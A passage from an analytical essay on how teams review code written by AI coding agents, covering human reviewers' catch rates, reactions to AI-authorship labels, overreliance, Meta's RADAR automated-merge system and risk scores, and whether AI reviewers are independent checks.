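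In a delegated arrangement, the agent commits the same patch without review. The patch still has to be correct, but a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the running system fails. The team therefore needs to know how much harm a failure could do, how it would detect one, and how it would recover. It also needs evidence that the agent behaves consistently, because the same agent will make the next decision unsupervised. Pranav V and colleagues suggest an audit log of what the agent did without review, test results that stay consistent across repeated runs, and a way to undo any change the agents merge.

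Their framework is conceptual and isn't supported by data. It also relies on the optimistic assumption that a developer who reads a faulty patch will catch the fault. But the distinction applies to AI reviewers as well as to the agents that write code.

When an AI reviewer only comments on changes, high precision is valuable because false alarms waste people's time, and a person may still catch what the reviewer misses. If the team merges every change that gets a clean AI review, no person checks for missed problems, so recall matters much more. Both companies' published figures mostly describe how people respond to findings, and OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall. This supports using the tools as advisers, but it is poor evidence for letting them approve changes alone.

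A safer way to give an AI reviewer some authority is to let its findings block a merge, since a wrong block only delays a change until someone looks at it. Anthropic explains how a team's own CI can do this using the number of serious findings.

People who supervise at the level of design can also lose sight of assumptions they still depend on. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves an architecture that one agent wrote and never looks at it again after a second agent builds on it. The developer still depends on every assumption in that architecture. If a fault appears later, the team needs to be able to trace it to the design decision that caused it, or agents may keep fixing the symptoms.

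### Learning the code without reviewing it

Review also teaches people the code, and they miss this when an AI does the reviewing. Osmani points out that this hardly matters to a person working alone, who has nobody to share the knowledge with. In a team, leaving review to agents could mean that everyone supervises a system none of them knows.

Thoughtworks accepts the risk but argues that waiting for comments on a pull request was always an inefficient way to learn. It proposes that a senior engineer, a junior engineer and an agent work together on a task. The senior shows how to think through the problem, the junior directs the work, and the agent writes the code. Whole teams can do the same for difficult designs. Thoughtworks calls the teaching "mentorship of intent" because seniors would explain goals, trade-offs and business needs and leave small coding habits to the agent. It also wants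 teams to occasionally read some of the agent's code together, to understand the system rather than find bugs.

Working together could teach more than review does, because the junior engineer hears the reasons while the choice is still open. At the shop, the two engineers could discuss why customers and staff need separate ways to fetch an order before an agent decides to combine them. But Thoughtworks offers no evidence that teams learn as much this way. Working together also takes time, since one hour of group reading a week would use six of the 30 hours the shop's engineers have for review.

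A weekly one-hour session would also cover little of the code. If the shop merges 40 changes a day, each as long as the median change at He's firm, it adds about 12,000 lines a week. At the recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, the session would cover less than 2% of them. The team would do best to spend that hour on code that many other parts depend on, and to use pairing for work where a wrong design would be hardest to undo.

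Some developers also want to keep writing code themselves. A respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues wanted to do some tasks without an agent, partly to stay able to judge what agents produce. Neither group reading nor an AI summary gives people practice in writing code, so a team that wants competent supervisors in five years may have to set aside some work for people to do by hand.

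## How well people catch faults in agent-written code

All four proposals leave some decisions to a person, who may read every change, review only the login code, or make the final decision to ship. The value of that person's approval depends on how often they notice faults.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can approve a faulty change or block a sound one. Suppose 100 changes arrive and 10 are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty changes blocks six and approves four. If she also wrongly blocks 10% of the 90 sound changes, she blocks nine and approves 81. Of the 85 changes she approves, four (4.7%) are faulty.

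Neither rate means much without the other, because anyone can catch more faults by blocking more changes. The table compares her with three other imaginary reviewers who see the same 100 changes.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught | Sound changes blocked | Changes approved | Faulty changes among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| The reviewer above | 60% | 10% | 85 | 4 (4.7%) |
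| More suspicious | 80% | 30% | 65 | 2 (3.1%) |
| Blocks half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The random reviewer catches half the faults, but a change she approves is as likely to be faulty as one that nobody reviewed. The changes the suspicious reviewer approves are the least likely to be faulty, but she also sends back 27 changes that have no faults. That may be justified for changes to the login system but not for internal reports.

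The value of an approval also depends on what the agents submit. If they take on harder work and 20 of the 100 changes are faulty, the first reviewer catches 12 and lets eight through. She now approves 80 changes, and 10% of them are faulty, the same share as before without any review, though her skill hasn't changed. A team that sees more production incidents therefore can't tell from the incidents alone whether its reviewers have become careless or its agents are making more mistakes.

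### The baseline from human-written code

The 60% in the example is invented. A real catch rate is hard to measure, because a team knows only about the faults that somebody found. Researchers therefore give people code with known faults and count how many they report. di Biase and colleagues (2018) tested whether splitting up a mixed change helps reviewers, and counted both defects found and false positives. Catch rates vary with the kind of fault, and reviewers do better on small changes than on large ones, so no single figure can serve as the normal rate for human-written code.

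A 2014 study of open-source projects by Beller and colleagues found that most changes that came out of review made the code easier to maintain by improving its structure or documentation. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that only 15% of the changes affected what the code does, though others usually quote it as finding about a quarter.

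So the number of review comments is a poor measure of faults. Reviewers at the firm in He's study wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes, but they may have been asking for better names and shorter functions.

### What an AI label does to a reviewer's judgement

Several experiments have asked whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both accepted faults and wrongly rejected code. The researchers asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit that answers a reviewer's comment. GitHub lets people accept such an edit with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI. Some revisions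 were correct and some weren't, so the researchers could count both kinds of mistake.

Developers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label mattered or that it changed the effect of complexity. This doesn't prove that labels have no effect, and Singh and colleagues treat the remaining differences as exploratory. But the results suggest that a team worried about careless approval of AI code should be just as worried about complex code from people. In the address form example, where the agent answers the reviewer's question with new code, the reviewer is more likely to accept a wrong answer if that code is hard to follow.

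In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' impressions of code and its author. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four snippets. One had four planted bugs, two had two each, and one had none. For each engineer, the researchers randomly presented the author as a Level 1 (junior) or Principal (very senior) engineer, and added a line to the change description stating whether the author had used AI.

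The line about AI made no detectable difference. Ratings of the author's competence fell by 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). But when the author appeared to be a Principal engineer, participants rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations higher, rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and considered it more secure.

These effects are small, and Butler and colleagues did not score whether anyone found the planted bugs, so the experiment did not measure catch rates. After some participants left no comments even on snippets with bugs, the researchers made at least one comment compulsory, a rule that covered 45% of the reviews. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code themselves. The label may matter more elsewhere. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company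 in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, and nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

The seniority result matters for agents because an agent's change often goes out under the name of the person who requested it. If that person is a respected senior engineer, reviewers may overrate the code, even if the engineer has barely read it. Butler and colleagues didn't test this case, since their label described AI as an assistant to a human author.

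An older experiment did find that people check code differently when they are told a language model wrote it. In 2024, Tang and colleagues had 28 students validate and repair code from a language model, and told them its source only some of the time. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the students performed better and put more effort into some forms of checking when they knew. Khojah and colleagues add that knowing the source made the students search more and look back and forth more often between code and comments. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because the students were repairing code, not deciding whether to merge it, and today's agents write much longer changes than the tools of 2024 did.

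Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became available. The researchers labelled some passages as written by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, and rotated the labels so that the same passage was labelled for some participants but not others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, and the difference grew with complexity. On one 25-line passage, they spent 15 seconds (60%) longer.

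Many participants said they had read the marked code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't support this. People's eyes make shorter jumps between resting points when they read line by line, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the mark. Participants spent longer on the marked code but read it in the same way. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs.

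In the interviews, 12 of the 32 participants said they changed what they looked for when they saw the mark. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it, so they concentrated on style and consistency. One of them, a test manager, still spent longer on marked files than on unmarked ones. A reviewer like this could miss more faults in agents' code, even though their viewing time would suggest they were taking more care over it.

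### Are generated faults harder to see?

These experiments mainly varied what people were told about the code, so they can show how reviewers react to an AI label but not whether an agent's faults are harder to spot than a person's. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that agents' faults are harder to spot, for several reasons.

Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. It is missing when a reviewer looks at an agent's change that has already passed CI, so she can approve the change while wrongly believing she understands it. In research Spinellis cites, students thought they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers far better than they could. He expects people to overestimate their understanding of code in the same way,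 and thinks junior programmers are most at risk because they lack the skills needed to notice the problem.

He says that people make mistakes in many ways, such as forgetting a step, misreading a requirement or clinging to a first idea, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model produces the text most likely to come next, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output less.

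The point about the control gate is sound, though it applies more to authors than to reviewers. Reviewers of human-written code never had to pass the gate, but the author had. When an agent writes the change, perhaps nobody has passed it.

There is good evidence that people misjudge their own code, but less evidence that AI causes this. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants solved two security tasks with or without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess the security of their code. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, but few participants said their code was insecure. On the first task, three people without Copilot and one with it said so. On the second, five without it and two with it did. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these judgements.

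Older experiments had conflicting results. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises one with 47 participants, in which developers using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Another, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences on a single task. All three experiments tested people who had just written the code, with or without help, so they are indirect evidence about reviewers.

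Spinellis's claim about plausible faults is harder to assess. In the Singh experiment, complexity misled developers to the same extent whatever the code's label, so at least part of the difficulty can arise without a special kind of fault. Agents may still make faults harder to catch by writing more complicated code. Some of Khojah's participants complained that AI code was needlessly complex. One said he would assume a person had a reason for writing something strange but would find the same code suspicious from an AI. Faults in human-written code can also look plausible. In an eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite, readers spent no longer on logically incorrect code than on correct code.

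Faults in agent-written code may also be hard to see because an agent that repairs its code until the tests pass leaves the reviewer mostly the faults that the tests can't detect. Careful human authors do the same, but an agent can go through many more rounds of repair before anyone else looks at the code.

In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents shared this worry, naming subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. A proper test of Spinellis's explanation would collect real faults from agents and from people, match them for size, complexity and seriousness, hide from reviewers whether an agent or a person wrote the code, and compare how many of each kind they catch. Neither the label experiments nor the security experiments did this, so the explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis.

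### Overreliance and what reduces it

Even if agents' faults are no harder to see, reviewers may not look for them. Overreliance leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the agent that combined the shop's two order functions describes its work as a refactoring with no change in behaviour. A reviewer who believes this and approves the change makes an error of commission. A reviewer who ignores the description but never asks who may view an order, because every check has passed, makes an error of omission.

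People can also rely on a system too little, often because false alarms have taught them to ignore it. This matters in review because 64.9% of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* reported lower initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human-authored ones. But distrust protects a team only if it makes reviewers look in the right places, and Khojah's distrustful participants read no more thoroughly than usual.

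According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on remedies for it in AI-assisted decisions. One remedy, making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, reduced overreliance. In code review, a reviewer could read the original request and list what might go wrong before opening the agent's description or any AI reviewer's findings. That list would probably include showing an order to someone who isn't allowed to see it, so the reviewer would look for the ownership check.

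Explanations are a less dependable remedy. They can increase overreliance, because a fluent account of a wrong answer is persuasive, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A busy reviewer may believe an agent's paragraph about how it preserved all access rules, but can confirm the claim in a minute if the agent points to the line that checks ownership and to a test that fails without that line.

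The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. The shop could keep a list of faults that its agents have introduced and its reviewers have missed, and show the relevant ones to anyone opening a similar change. A general warning to be careful would probably help less. Spinellis ends by urging reviewers to be more vigilant, but Khojah and colleagues found that many companies already ask for this in their AI policies without explaining how to do it.

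Most of this evidence comes from outside code review, so a team could reasonably adopt these remedies but can't be sure they will work. The remedies also take time, which reviewers are short of, and people can comply with them without thinking. For example, a remark about a variable name would satisfy the compulsory comment requirement in the Microsoft experiment.

### Measuring catch rates on realistic changes

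The participants in these experiments mostly read short pieces of code from projects they didn't know. Khojah and colleagues removed links to other files so that a review would take no more than 10 minutes. Such a test could not include a fault like the lost ownership check, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing another part of the system. A team's own reviewers know the product and should do better. But they have deadlines, and they don't expect a fault in nearly every file, whereas three of the four snippets in the Microsoft experiment and all four of Khojah's files contained bugs. A reviewer who has just approved 30 sound changes has little reason to study the next one closely. These differences affect the catch rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

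Researchers also choose the faults they plant, and may choose ones that agents rarely make. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) avoids this problem by observing 14 people as they worked with an AI assistant that made its own mistakes. Only two caught security issues that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it raised one he hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The first fault closely resembles the one in the shop's order function. Most participants let faults of this general kind through, although 14 people are too few for a reliable rate.

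Records of real projects avoid artificial conditions, but they don't isolate the reviewer's contribution. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs back to the merged changes that introduced them. The share of changes that introduced a bug differed significantly between agents and people in only one quarter. As in the example of the 100 changes, this might mean that agents' changes were about as sound as people's before review, or that they were worse and reviewers caught the extra faults. The method also misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

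*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) describes an experiment that addresses several of these problems. Participants direct a coding agent to write a Python function inside a larger program. They can read the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Some functions are correct, some are wrong and fail the visible checks, and some are wrong but pass every check. The last group shows whether people notice faults that the checks miss, and the correct functions show how often people object without cause. The tasks are still single functions, and the participants requested the code themselves, so the experiment is more a test of people who direct agents than of independent reviewers.

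A company could run a similar exercise on its own code. It could put the faults behind its past production incidents into copies of recent agent changes and mix these with sound changes in the review queue, with merging disabled. Reviewers should know that the exercise is taking place but not which changes belong to it. This would measure how often reviewers miss faults and how often they wrongly flag sound changes, among people who know the product and have other work to do.

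The main difficulty in measuring how well reviewers catch faults is getting enough faults to test them on. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, a test with 20 planted faults could easily produce an estimate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Narrowing that range to between 50% and 70% takes about 92 faults. Auditing a random sample of ordinary changes is even less informative, because so few of them are faulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example for automated graders in which a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

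The shop would learn most by recording which types of fault its reviewers miss. They might catch nine out of ten missing error messages but only two out of ten missing permission checks. Spending longer on every change would then help little, but a test that requests another customer's order would catch a missing permission check on orders every time it ran.

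## Whether risk can be judged before anyone reads the change

Trust tiers save reviewers' time only if a team can tell which changes are dangerous before a person reads them. The team therefore has to rely on information a program can gather: who or what wrote the change, which files it touches, how earlier changes of the same kind turned out, and how an AI model assesses the code.

Meta does this on a very large scale. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) is the company's own account of the system. Over the previous year, changes per developer had grown by 51%, agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours had fallen.

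### Predicting incidents

RADAR builds on an older tool, the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta developed it for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company stopped merging changes because few engineers were available and many people were using its products. Release engineers first decided which changes could still be merged, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). Later, experts listed sensitive files and Meta blocked every change to them. The list needed constant upkeep, and it blocked even a change that only added a comment to a listed file.

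A statistical model then replaced the list. It uses about a dozen features of a change, including its size, the number of files it touches, whether those files have caused incidents before, whether they belong to a critical service, and how many changes the author has already merged. Abreu and colleagues also trained language models on past changes so the score could take the code itself into account. They tested both kinds of model on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, which included 305 severe incidents.

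| Changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by chance | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

When the best model flagged 10% of changes, it caught about four times as many incidents as random flagging would, so some of the risk can be detected in advance. But it still missed more than half of the incidents, and over 99% of the changes it flagged were harmless. According to Meta (2025), the risk score has since allowed the company to end its major code freezes.

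Incidents are hard to predict partly because they are rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, put the rate at Meta at about two in a thousand changes and say that prediction models "tend to perform poorly" as a result. Engineers also want to know why their change was flagged, so Liu and colleagues highlight the two blocks of the change that received the most attention from the model. In past changes that had caused outages, these blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average. They covered the lines that experts blamed in only 54% of cases, so a reviewer who read nothing else would miss the cause nearly half the time.

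### How RADAR sorts changes

RADAR first sorts changes by source, because a program making the same edit everywhere carries different risks from an engineer writing something new. It then applies a threshold to the risk score. The P5 threshold admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest 50%.

| Source | Check on the source | AI review of each change | Usual threshold |
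|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that makes mechanical edits | Engineers approve the program once | No | None |
| AI model that makes similar edits in many places | Engineers approve its configuration | Yes | P20 |
| Agent following a runbook (stored instructions for one kind of task) | Recent record, daily limit and list of banned runbooks | Yes | P50 for trusted runbooks, P20 for others |
| Human author | Role, experience and responsibility for a running service | Yes | P5 |

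The default threshold is strictest for people, which makes sense because a runbook does one narrow job, such as removing unused code or moving old code to a new framework, and builds up a record of doing it. An engineer who asks a general coding agent for a new feature, such as the shop's address form, would probably submit the change under their own name, so the P5 threshold would apply. RADAR's looser thresholds are for repetitive maintenance, so its results are weak evidence about agents that build new features.

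To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. RADAR blocks runbooks with "test" in their names because Meta wants people to oversee automated changes to its test infrastructure. Regardless of score, the automatic route also excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules and code that needs extra reviews.

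The AI reviewer then reads the change and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Safe edits include removing unused code, refactoring without changing behaviour, adding tests or logging, and updating documentation. Risk signals include bugs, security vulnerabilities, slow code, major structural changes and anything that would take a lot of effort to review. The AI reviewer approves a change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. If it finds any risk signal, a person reviews the change.

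RADAR also applies fixed checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as CI results and searches for banned phrases and files. If an agent's change passes everything, it merges after a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. If a person's change passes, its author can merge it and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that also passes a stricter set of checks may not need the later review.

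Each part of Meta can adjust these settings. One part has effectively turned off the risk score for automated sources and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

### Two changes at the gates

Two hypothetical changes show how the checks work together. In the first, an agent with a runbook for removing unused code deletes a date-formatting function that nothing calls any more. The runbook is on the trusted list, has a clean record and hasn't reached its daily limit. The change's predicted risk is lower than that of 69% of changes, so it passes P50 but would have failed P20. The AI reviewer recognises the removal of unused code and gives a confidence of nine. The build and tests pass, nobody objects during the delay, and RADAR merges the change.

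In the second, an agent with a trusted runbook for simplifying code replaces the shop's two functions for fetching an order with the one that lacks an ownership check. The runbook's record is clean and the change touches no excluded files. The change is also short, and the files it touches have never caused an incident, so it passes P50 too. But the AI reviewer notices that customers can now open other people's orders. This is a security vulnerability, so the change goes to a person.

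Only the AI reviewer caught the problem. If it had classed the edit as a refactoring that didn't change behaviour, RADAR would have merged it. The agent's description could also mislead the risk score, because Meta's language models read a change's title and test plan along with the code, and an agent may have written all three.

### What Meta reports

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its busiest it reviewed about 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production-incident rate.

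Both rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't merge. People may have merged some of those later, but if none of those changes caused a revert or an incident, the rates for the changes RADAR merged would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be a little over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. This can't be literal, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction is about 77% if they mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if they mean 3.3 times as long. They report a smaller fall of 35% in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

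Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, which doubled the share of changes that could pass the risk score. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes in the latest week, but the paper doesn't give the rate before the move, so readers can't tell how much it helped. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse, but they report only one revert ratio and one incident ratio across all 535,290 changes. Incidents could have become more common after the move without showing up in those ratios. Comparing the newly admitted changes with those that already qualified would be more informative.

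### Why a low incident rate was likely anyway

RADAR picks changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest no matter who reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 100,000 changes with 100 incidents, it would divide them like this:

| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
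|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| All others | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

Even before any review, the unflagged changes are about 14 times less likely to cause an incident. Suppose an automated system now reviews these 90,000 changes and people review the 10,000 flagged ones. If neither catches anything, the automated system will still appear about 14 times safer. The incident rate among changes that people review will also have risen from 0.1% to 0.6%, although no reviewer has become worse at the job.

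The example uses a better score than the one Abreu and colleagues measured. With a score that catches 40% of incidents instead of 60%, the difference is sixfold. But the same effect appears in their 2023 data. Peer review was standard for all code at Meta then, yet the half of changes that the best model ranked as riskier caused nearly eight times as many severe incidents as the other half.

RADAR is much more selective than the risk score alone. It leaves out sensitive code, sources with poor records and any change the AI reviewer rates as risky, so selection could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference. The paper's statistical tests show that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't separate the effect of the review from the effect of choosing safe changes.

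So the results support the claim that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents even when nobody reads them first, but they don't show that automated review is as good as human review. If other changes cause incidents at about the general rate of two in a thousand, RADAR's rate is around one in 25,000, or roughly 20 incidents among the changes it reviewed. According to a footnote, Meta's experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though these experts work for the company that built the system.

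### A randomised comparison

Meta could test this by randomly splitting changes that have passed every RADAR check into two groups. One group would merge automatically as before, while the other would also need a person's approval. The groups would have the same risk on average, so any large difference in incidents would come from the human review. Incident investigators should not know which group a change belonged to, and the trial should also count reverts and later bug fixes.

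The main problem is sample size. If automatic merging led to one incident in 25,000 changes and human review halved that rate, each group would need about 1.2 million changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People would have to review 1.2 million changes that RADAR classifies as safe, which is the work it is meant to spare them. Comparing revert rates would take fewer changes because reverts are more common. If 1% of automatic merges were reverted and human review halved that rate, about 4,700 changes in each group would be enough.

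Meta could also limit the trial to changes between P25 and P50, where a person's judgement is more likely to matter. Or it could compare changes just below the threshold with changes just above it. A change at the 49th percentile is about as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can merge automatically.

Whichever design Meta chose, the trial would compare RADAR with human review as people practise it. If the reviewers approved nearly every change without reading it, the two groups would do equally well, and the trial would not show how much a careful reader might have caught.

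### What a label leaves out

Most teams don't have a risk score and might sort changes by labels such as "bug fix" or "new feature". In a paper of September 2026, Wang and Liu argue that such labels are poor proxies for what a change demands of a coding agent. They rely on a study from the same month by Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, who examined 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks and 14,922 attempts at them by six agent configurations. For each task, they measured the reference solution in three ways:

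- Spread describes how widely the edits reach. Two changes may each alter 100 lines in two files, but one divides them 90 to 10 and the other 50 to 50. On a scale of evenness from 0 to 1, the first scores 0.47 and the second 1. A separate figure gives the share of the project's folders that a change reaches.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines. A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 50 lines with 50 others scores 0.5.
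- Centrality describes the code that the change affects: how many other parts depend on it, how many it depends on, how often people have edited it recently, and how large and complex it is.

Two of the benchmarks consist mostly of bug fixes, but they differed on all three measures. Every other pair differed on at least two, including pairs made up mostly of new features. One benchmark counts edits to existing functions as features, while another removes working code for the agent to restore.

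At the shop, too, changes with the same label can differ. Correcting the wording of an error message and repairing the function that fetches orders are both bug fixes, but far more of the shop depends on the function. All six configurations tended to do better on changes with lower spread and centrality, though the links were modest, at 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study compares whole collections of tasks whose makers used different selection rules, so it doesn't measure how well a label predicts the difficulty of a single task. Success means only that a change passed the benchmark's tests. Shayanfar and colleagues warn that their results don't establish thresholds for escalating changes or automating review.

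Measured features may still predict risk better than labels. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that features of the solution, the code base and the written request predict an agent's success. The solution doesn't exist when a team decides whether to give an agent a task, but by the time of review the agent has produced a change that a program can measure without trusting the agent's description.

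The team would need a separate baseline for each agent. In Shayanfar's study, 60–70% of the Qwen configurations' successful solutions touched more than twice as many files as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 touched about the same number as the reference in 54% of its solutions. If the team switched agents, its changes could look riskier only because the new agent edits more files.

### When a dangerous change looks safe

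In the example of 100,000 changes, 40 of the 100 incidents come from changes the score didn't flag. If a team merges those changes automatically, all 40 faults may reach users without anyone having read the code.

Leaving the unflagged changes unreviewed can still be sensible. Reviewing all 90,000 of them at 20 minutes each would take 30,000 hours. If people caught a quarter of the 40 faults, preventing each incident would take 3,000 hours of review, which is far too much for a broken page layout.

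But a leak of medical records or a permanent loss of data may well outweigh 3,000 hours of work. The Diff Risk Score predicts whether a change will cause an incident, not how much harm the incident will do. The published results count every incident equally, so a system could catch most incidents and still miss the few that do most of the damage. If a change could cause an incident 20 times as harmful as a typical one, a team should require a much lower probability of an incident before leaving the change unread.

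A risk score based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of fault. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents wrote much of Meta's code, and they expect the models to need retraining as software development changes. Some of the statistical model's inputs are less informative when an agent writes the code. The number of changes an engineer has merged used to indicate experience, but an engineer who runs many agents can merge hundreds of changes without learning much about the files involved.

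### Limiting the damage

Supporters of systems like RADAR reply that the sorting doesn't have to be perfect if the team can contain the mistakes. Each part of Meta can tighten its thresholds, a runbook loses its clean record after an incident, and engineers can pause an automated source or ban it permanently. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook also restrict how many changes a faulty runbook can merge before someone notices. Over three days, it could merge up to 30 changes at the lowest limit and 6,000 at the highest.

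A clean record is stronger evidence of safety for a runbook that merges many changes than for one that merges few. A runbook that merges 10 changes a day produces 600 in 60 days. Even if none of them causes an incident, its true incident rate could be as high as 0.5% at the 95% confidence level, more than twice Meta's average. At 2,000 changes a day, the same clean record would mean a rate of at most 0.0025% at the same confidence level. Meta is right to raise the limit only for runbooks with established safety records, but a new runbook can merge changes automatically before there is much evidence about its safety.

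The delay before merging helps only if someone looks at the change in that time. Users have little reason to look at changes RADAR has already approved, so the delay is probably most useful when an engineer happens to know about a conflict or hears of trouble elsewhere.

Smaller teams would find much of this hard to copy. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 changes with 1,981 incidents. At 40 changes a day and Meta's incident rate, the online shop would have about 19 incidents a year and would need about a century to collect as many examples. A model trained elsewhere might help. The best language model worked about as well in a second part of Meta as in the part that supplied its training data, but both parts share the company's tools and habits. Meta also releases changes to a few users first, so it can catch some faults before they reach everyone. A shop without staged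 releases would do better to start with a few fixed rules and a very small automatic tier.

Pauses and source records work best against faults that appear quickly and happen more than once. If a single change deletes every customer's order history, pausing the agent afterwards won't restore it. A team should therefore have a person review any change that could do irreversible harm, whatever its predicted risk. RADAR similarly keeps code under financial-reporting rules out of its automatic route.

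## Whether AI reviewers are an independent check

A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. Its catch rate when tested alone can mislead a team, because both checks may catch the same faults.

Suppose the tests for the shop's code miss 20% of faults and an AI reviewer, measured separately, also misses 20%. Of 100 faults, 20 get past the tests. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the tests' misses, the reviewer catches 16 of those 20 and four (4%) reach customers. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults that the tests missed, all 20 reach customers, the same number as without the reviewer.

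Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If each check misses a share m of faults, and c is the correlation between their misses (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), the share that both miss is:

m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If the tests and the AI reviewer each miss 20 of 100 faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 faults get past both. The reviewer catches only eight of the 20 faults that the tests miss, or 40%, although its measured catch rate is 80%. A check that misses half of all faults would do slightly better if its misses were unrelated to the tests' misses, because only 10 faults would get through.

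Some correlation is inevitable, since some faults are hard for anybody to see. Using one model as both author and reviewer probably increases it. An agent fixes the mistakes it detects while it works, so the faults left are mostly ones that its model tends to overlook. The calculation also assumes that faults are accidental, and code review in general assumes that the author isn't trying to mislead the reviewer.

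### Faults against rules that nobody wrote down

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted fault per function. AI models reviewed every function five times without being told what it was supposed to do. Zietsman also tested the same code with executable scenarios, which are tests that describe a required behaviour in nearly plain language.

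The first set contained five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Claude, which had also written the code, found all of them in every run.

The second set of faults broke the conventions of particular trades. Claude found three of them in every run, including an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days. In four runs out of five, it found a mistake about how share options dilute a company's ownership. It never found the last fault, in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In each run, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but called the code correct.

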